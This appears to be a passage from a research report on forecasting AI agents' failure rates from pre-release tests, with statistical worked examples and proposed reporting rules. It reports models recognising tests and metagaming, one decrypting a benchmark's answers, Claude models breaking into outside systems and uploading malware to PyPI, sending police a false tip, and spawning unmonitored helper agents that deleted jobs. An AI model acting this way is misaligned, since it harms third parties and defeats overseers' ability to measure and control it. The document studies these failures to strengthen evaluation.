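Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. This model could look up the original run, a copy of the code from the date of that run, and past responses to similar requests. It also had read-only access to network services.

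A separate model then tried to pick out the real continuation from a real and a simulated one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about as often as if it had guessed. Misbehaviour rates in the replay were also similar to real ones.

This result is promising for agents that behave much like their predecessors. The original run is less useful when the new model behaves very differently, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it kept working on obstacles that had stopped earlier models.

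### Rates that move within one deployment

Annualizing January's return assumes that the other months will resemble January. Williams and colleagues found evidence against the same assumption for chatbots. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it changed between successive models.

The pattern reversed for the most variable quarter of behaviours, where the change from one model to the next was larger. The analysis leaves out GPT-5.4 because its record was too short.

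OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so changes in what users asked can't account for all of the variation. Chance probably explains some of it too. The team's GPT-5 sample contained about 200,000 conversations from 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice in a typical week, so one extra case could double its measured rate.

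If much of the variation is real, a forecast should use the most recent conversations available. Williams and colleagues sampled from a longer period to cover more kinds of use and protect against seasonal effects, but later concluded that recent traffic might have been better.

The team repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error grew only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Older conversations are therefore still useful to outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's recent traffic. The result also suggests that two years of change in how people use chatbots didn't change these rates much, although WildChat contains nothing like the work that companies now give to agents.

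The check on GPT-5.4 covers only two weeks, less than 4% of a year. Its sample of about 700,000 conversations was large enough to measure the rates in those two weeks quite precisely. But it includes no summer holidays, when students have no homework to ask about, and no later changes to the system prompt. It also starts on day 7, so it leaves out the first rush of users trying the new model.

It may be impossible to check a projection against a full year of one chat model's use, because developers replace models so quickly. The team's sample for GPT-5.1 runs from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and its sample for GPT-5.2 starts two days later. A yearly rate for ChatGPT would therefore cover several models, so nobody could forecast it in January by testing only the model in use at the time.

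### When a model can recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can make projections wrong at any sample size, because the rate measured in tests can differ from the rate in real use. In an extreme case, a model would misbehave in 1 in 1,000 conversations that it took to be real and never in those it took to be tests. If it recognized 99% of test conversations and mistook 5% of real ones for tests, it would misbehave in 1 per 100,000 test conversations and 95 per 100,000 real ones.

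Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. They also searched for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee its work.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Metagaming |
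|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

(Tests for scheming tempt a model to deceive or sabotage. Tests for reward hacking check whether it will get a high score without doing the task properly.)

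The separate copy identified nearly every test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It judged replayed conversations to be real about as often as it did actual ones, which is unsurprising because real users wrote them.

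A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily do so unprompted or act on it. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning on the programming test, though its copy identified every one. But in the tests for scheming and reward hacking, the graders judged that metagaming often influenced the model's behaviour. Rates from such tests are a poor basis for projecting behaviour in ordinary use, even after allowing for how rare the tempting situations are. Written reasoning may also be incomplete, so awareness could be higher on all these tests.

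Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers. A customer who used that score to forecast the model's research ability would overestimate it, because real research questions have no answer key.

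### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Deployment simulation can only find misbehaviour that occurs in the conversations it replays. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it at least once, while a billion real conversations would include about 100 cases.

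An audit might overlook a new kind of misbehaviour that appears only once, so the team assumed that its audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear about 20 times on average and almost always at least ten times. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, so if the assumption holds, it is unlikely that any new misbehaviour was more common than 1 in 35,000. At a billion replies a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost 29,000 cases a day.

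The evidence that the audit works comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team later ran the audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was also for calculator hacking, so finding a problem in a simulation doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its rate.

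Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, and they cite extreme-value forecasts as related work. Neither approach would help with a failure that depends on a new ability, such as using a tool the previous model didn't have, because no old conversation would require that ability.

### What other developers have published

Anthropic has published related figures, but they measure past behaviour and have no earlier forecast to be compared with. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates from the company's monitoring. The model got around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 2 in a million. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog examine whether agents alter records or hide a code change. These help developers decide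 what to measure but don't give a rate in ordinary use.

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic also documented failures that its tests before release hadn't predicted. In four incidents, Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic concluded that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it calls building tests that represent deployment an open research problem.

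The incident rate also depends heavily on which transcripts count as exposure. Anthropic first found three incidents, involving six runs, in about 141,000 transcripts where it thought the model could have reached the internet. If each run counts as one transcript, that is about 1 in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and confirmed four incidents, involving seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, mainly because the model had little or no opportunity for such an attack in most of those transcripts.

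Afterwards, Anthropic rebuilt the worst case as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The comparison suggests that the newer models improved, but projecting these rates onto real use would also require knowing how often such a situation arises.

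### Failures that monitoring finds late or misses

Comparing a projection with what happened after release requires finding the failures that occurred. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but one case was discovered only months later.

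On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited destructive submissions but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. The police had marked it as spam and didn't learn what it was until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

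Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip. A comparison that relied on known incidents and ended on day 21 would have counted that run as a success. These were the company's own test runs, and problems in customers' private use could take longer to find.

Some activity goes unmonitored. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. Automated systems had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs ended. The first search for the cybersecurity incidents also missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic did not find a January incident until August.

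A commentary on Anthropic's August risk report (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes another gap. An agent started helper agents that ran outside the monitoring system, and one deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the helpers because of the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Incomplete monitoring can make an accurate forecast look much too pessimistic. If monitors cover 60% of an agent's work and catch half of the failures there, they will record 30% of all failures. If a developer correctly forecast 10 failures, the monitors would record only 3. To correct the record, the developer has to estimate both percentages, for example by planting known failures and counting how many the monitors catch.

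Anthropic did something similar with the transcripts of its cybersecurity incidents. The safeguards on one released model would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and those on its coding products would have blocked two. But even three out of three is weak evidence, because it is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true block rate as low as 37%.

A new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the run would have missed the worst incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that its environment was simulated. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

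OpenAI's comparison avoids the delay because its graders check a sample of all eligible conversations instead of waiting for someone to report a problem. But it uses the same graders for the forecast and the outcome, so the same kinds of errors can affect both equally. If the graders missed half of the cases in which GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results, the forecast of 198 and the measured rate of 207 would still agree, but the true figures would both be around 400.

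## Deciding whether to project and how to report it

A firm has to decide how to use an agent before it can see any outcomes. It can take the checks in an order that lets it stop early if a projection would be worthless:

1. Name the decision, and the failure rate at which it would change.
2. State the window and the exposure.
3. Put a range around the measured rate.
4. Identify what is longer in deployment: the number of uses, the length of each task or the period.
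5. Test the assumption that goes with each of these.
6. Project under every model of failure that still fits the evidence.
7. Set a date for comparing the projection with outcomes.

The decision comes first because it determines how accurate the projection has to be.

### Two harmful actions in 400 runs

Suppose a firm tests an agent on 400 half-hour runs. In two of them, the agent deletes a customer's file that it had no instruction to touch. The firm plans to use the agent for 10,000 runs a day for a year. It keeps backups, and its support staff can restore 100 files a day. The decision depends on whether the agent will delete files in more than 1% of runs.

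The test covered 400 runs, or 200 hours of work, and the planned deployment is 3.65 million runs over a year. The measured rate of 0.5% projects to 18,250 deletions a year, or 50 a day, which the staff could handle. But the test had only two deletions, and each adds 9,125 to the yearly projection, so one more would have raised it to 27,375.

The exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.06% to 1.8%, or between 2,200 and 65,000 deletions a year (6 to 180 a day). The staff's limit of 100 a day falls inside this range, so the test result doesn't settle the decision even for half-hour runs. The range also assumes 400 independent runs. If the firm ran 50 tasks eight times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the test provides only about as much information as 89 independent runs, and the upper end rises to about 500 deletions a day.

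The projection also depends on two assumptions unrelated to length. If the grader catches only half of all deletions, the projection doubles from 18,250 to 36,500. If every test run gave the agent access to customers' files but only a tenth of real runs will, it falls from 18,250 to 1,825. The firm can check the first assumption by having people reread the 398 runs that passed, and the second by looking at the jobs customers plan to submit.

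Now suppose that real runs last eight hours, or 16 half-hours. If the hazard is constant, the chance that a run ends without a deletion is 0.995^16, or 92.3%. About 7.7% of runs would have a deletion, or about 280,000 runs a year. The table compares this result with those under other assumptions, including the Weibull curves for hazards that fall or rise during a run.

| Effect of length | Eight-hour runs affected | Affected runs a year | Sampling range |
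|---|---|---|---|
| Length makes no difference | 0.5% | 18,250 | 2,200 to 65,000 |
| Falling hazard (shape 0.6) | 2.6% | 95,000 | 12,000 to 330,000 |
| Constant hazard | 7.7% | 281,000 | 35,000 to 920,000 |
| Rising hazard (shape 1.2) | 13% | 476,000 | 61,000 to 1.4 million |

The first row would be right if every deletion came from misreading the request at the start. It is the only row whose main projection is below the staff's limit of 36,500 a year. With a constant hazard, even the low end of the range would take up nearly all their time.

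Because of sampling error, the top of each row's range is 24 to 30 times the bottom. The main projections also differ by a factor of up to 26 depending on the choice of model. Testing more half-hour runs would reduce only the sampling error.

The shape of the hazard also affects how the firm should run the agent. If the firm splits each job into 16 fresh half-hour sessions, about 7.7% of jobs will be affected, whichever row is right. Splitting would therefore help if the hazard rises during a run, make no difference if it is constant, and make things worse if it falls.

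To find out, the firm has to test some eight-hour runs. If the hazard is constant at the measured rate, 40 such runs have a 96% chance of including at least one deletion. If length makes no difference, the chance is only 18%. Forty clean runs would be good evidence against the 7.7% figure, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the firm needs about 300 clean eight-hour runs, which 100 copies of the agent could finish in a day.

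The remaining assumption is that the rate will hold for a year. The firm can rely less on this assumption by projecting over a shorter period. If it retests the agent every month, it needs to project only 30 days ahead. For half-hour runs, that gives 1,500 deletions, with a sampling range of 180 to 5,400. The firm should retest sooner if the model or its tools change significantly.

To compare its projection with outcomes, the firm should fix its definition of a harmful action and its grader before launch, as Williams and colleagues did in their deployment simulation. They propose checking after release whether any important kind of misbehaviour was missing from the list, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones. The firm could make its first comparison within a day of launch. The first 1,000 eight-hour runs would include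 about 5 affected runs if run length makes no difference, and about 77 if the hazard is constant.

### When to report only the measurement

A projection can be useful even when its range is wide. If even one deletion a year were unacceptable, 2,200 and 65,000 deletions a year would both rule out the launch, and the firm wouldn't need a better estimate. The firm should stop projecting when the measured rate doesn't apply to the planned use, or when the evidence could support either decision and the firm can't gather more.

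| Result | Problem with projecting | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 400 runs, but the firm can accept only one in a million | The evidence allows rates thousands of times too high | 0 of 400, with an upper bound of 0.75% |
| Failures occurred in staged situations, and nobody knows how often these arise in use | The rate has no matching exposure in deployment | The rate in those situations |
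| The model recognized the test and changed its behaviour | Its behaviour in use may be different | The result and the signs of recognition |
| The developer has since changed the model, tools or safeguards | The rate describes an older system | The result, with its date and version |
| Real tasks are much longer than any in the test, and plausible models lead to different decisions | The choice of model decides the answer | The result and the lengths tested |
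| The grader makes errors about as often as the agent fails | The failures may be grading errors | The count after people have checked it |

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is an example of a staged situation. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 36%), and its actions affected real people and organizations.

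Multiplying even the 10% by a year of ordinary use would be meaningless, because few users ask for anything like this and the released models have safeguards. The measurement is still alarming, and a developer could project it onto other cybersecurity tests with the same setup, because the exposure is the same.

It is harder to rule out that a model recognizes when it is being tested. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this evaluation awareness might weaken the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did, partly addresses the problem.

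### What one success proves, and what a clean test can't

A single success can show that a model has a capability. If an agent breaks into a well-defended network once, it has shown that it can, and no confidence interval is needed. People do have to check that the success was genuine, because the model may have found the answer key instead of solving the problem. One success also doesn't show that the agent is reliable, so a customer who wants the work done every day still needs a success rate.

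A clean short test can't show that a harm is absent. Even if the agent had deleted nothing in its 400 runs, the firm couldn't have ruled out about 27,000 deletions a year.

Showing that a dangerous capability is absent is just as difficult. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. Those successes directly showed new abilities, but METR couldn't set an upper limit with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment also relied on the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

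The consequences of error also differ. A customer who overestimates a useful capability pays for an agent that fails, and usually finds out from the unfinished work. A customer who underestimates it keeps paying people to do work the agent could have done. Both mistakes are expensive, but the customer can usually reverse them.

Overestimating a dangerous capability leads a developer to delay a release or add safeguards unnecessarily, while underestimating it can give attackers a tool that the developer can't take back. Similarly, if the firm overestimates a harm rate such as deletions, it hires too many support staff, but if it underestimates the rate, customers lose access to their files.

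It therefore makes sense to plan around the low end of the range for a useful capability, and around the high end for a dangerous capability or a rate of harm. A firm that uses the middle of the range for everything will be too confident that the agent is both useful and safe.

### Carrying a low-risk judgment to stronger models

A safety claim depends on capability when a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't do much damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as they stood on 15 July. One risk it covers is that a model with access to an organization's systems might tamper with them in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased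 Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

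Whether a low risk rating applies to other models depends on why it was low. If the July models were safe because they reliably did what Anthropic wanted, a stronger model trained in the same way might be safe too, though someone would have to check. If they were safe because they couldn't cause a catastrophe, we can infer little from the rating about a model that could.

To apply the judgment to a stronger model, Anthropic would have to name the abilities the current model lacks and show that the stronger one still lacks them. The first claim in its argument is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around evaluations and monitoring. The argument relies heavily on this claim because a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden it. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies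 "might change suddenly with scale", so a gradual trend up to the latest model wouldn't guarantee a gradual next step. METR had trouble finding tasks hard enough for Mythos 5, which suggests that missing abilities will also become harder to prove.

The judgment is likely to go out of date quickly. METR's October review appeared 97 days after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5, which the review doesn't cover. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, 97 days would bring as much progress as 194 days did before.

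METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the same risk.

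In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR also reviewed, Anthropic explicitly argued that its finding of very low sabotage risk applied to future models within a specified scope. Specifying a scope is better than leaving it unstated if the report also lists results that would end it, such as a model passing a particular test of hiding its actions from monitors. Regular reassessment would catch changes that nobody thought to list. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than a single assessment at each model's release. Periodic assessments can also cover models that a company uses internally but hasn't released.

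### Reporting rules modelled on GIPS

The investment standards keep actual results separate from simulated ones, and AI developers could do the same without giving up projections. No standards body has adopted the rules below for AI evaluations. They are one way to apply the idea:

1. Put the measured result first, with its window, its exposure and the version of the system, and count every attempt.
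2. Put any projection under its own heading, labelled as a projection, and never in a table of measured results.
3. List the assumptions, and say how the developer tested each one or that it didn't.
4. Give a range that covers both sampling error and rival models, and name the kinds of failure it leaves out.
5. State when the projection expires, and which changes to the system would end it sooner.
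6. Publish the outcome next to the original projection.

For the 400-run case, the measured result would be "2 harmful actions in 400 half-hour runs". A separate entry could read "Projection for a year of eight-hour runs: 2,200 to 1.4 million affected runs. We tested no run longer than half an hour." Readers could tell from this entry, but not from "18,250 incidents a year", that the evidence for eight-hour runs is poor.

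Reports need to describe exposure precisely because developers can choose among several totals. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, and that a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. The flagged transcripts are a better measure of exposure to break-ins than the full total, and dividing by them makes the incident rate 52 times as high.

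Some organizations already follow parts of these rules. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, at the top. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish both forecasts and outcomes in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and known risks.

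Confidential evidence is a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such a table shows readers how much they have to take on trust, but it doesn't let them check the conclusions. Developers could at least publish the number of runs and failures behind each projection, which would rarely reveal how they built a model.

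Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of auditing. She argues that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others can clearly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on risk "even over a horizon of months".

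This is a serious problem for copying the outside verification that GIPS recommends. A verifier could confirm that a developer ran 400 tests and reported both failures, but couldn't certify that the tests measured the right thing. The reporting rules are less ambitious, since a developer can state its counts, assumptions and expiry date before anyone has settled the science. That would give researchers the claims that Cotra says are missing. But a neat report could also make a poor test look more rigorous than it is, so the third rule, on untested assumptions, is probably the most important.

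### When the decision can't wait

The firm may have to hire its support staff next week, long before it can finish more tests. If the evaluator reports only "2 in 400", someone will multiply that by the planned number of daily runs and treat 50 deletions a day as the forecast. The evaluator would probably make a better projection.

But the evaluator can report how likely each failure rate is instead of giving a single figure. Suppose it costs $20 a day to be able to restore one more file a day, and each file that the staff can't restore costs the firm $500. Adding capacity is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above 20/500, or 4%. If the firm initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible and uses the agent only for half-hour runs, it should pay for about 165 restorations a day. If it planned for 50, there would be about a two in three chance that the average day needed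 more. The firm can't work this out from a single figure because it has to know how likely the higher rates are.

A developer can use the errors in its past forecasts to set the range for a new one. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were mostly within a factor of two, and all the larger misses were underestimates. A new forecast of 100 cases should therefore come with a range of at least 50 to 200 and a warning that the real number has often been higher.

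The range "2,200 to 1.4 million" can help the firm decide how to launch, even though it is too wide to plan a year around and an eager manager may quote only the low end. It rules out a full launch when staff can restore only 100 deletions a day, unless the firm is willing to gamble, and it suggests a smaller launch instead. At the highest rate in the table of rival models, about 40% of eight-hour runs would be affected, so 250 runs on the first day would mean about 99 deletions, just within what the staff can restore. By the next morning the firm would also have much better evidence, because 250 runs would include about 19 affected runs if the hazard is constant and only one or two if run length makes no difference.

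A small launch works here because the firm can undo the damage. If the agent were sending payments that nobody could recover, even one failure on the first day would be unacceptable. Even 300 clean eight-hour runs would not rule out a failure rate of 1%, or 100 lost payments a day at full scale. The firm would do better to require a person's approval for each payment than to refine the projection.
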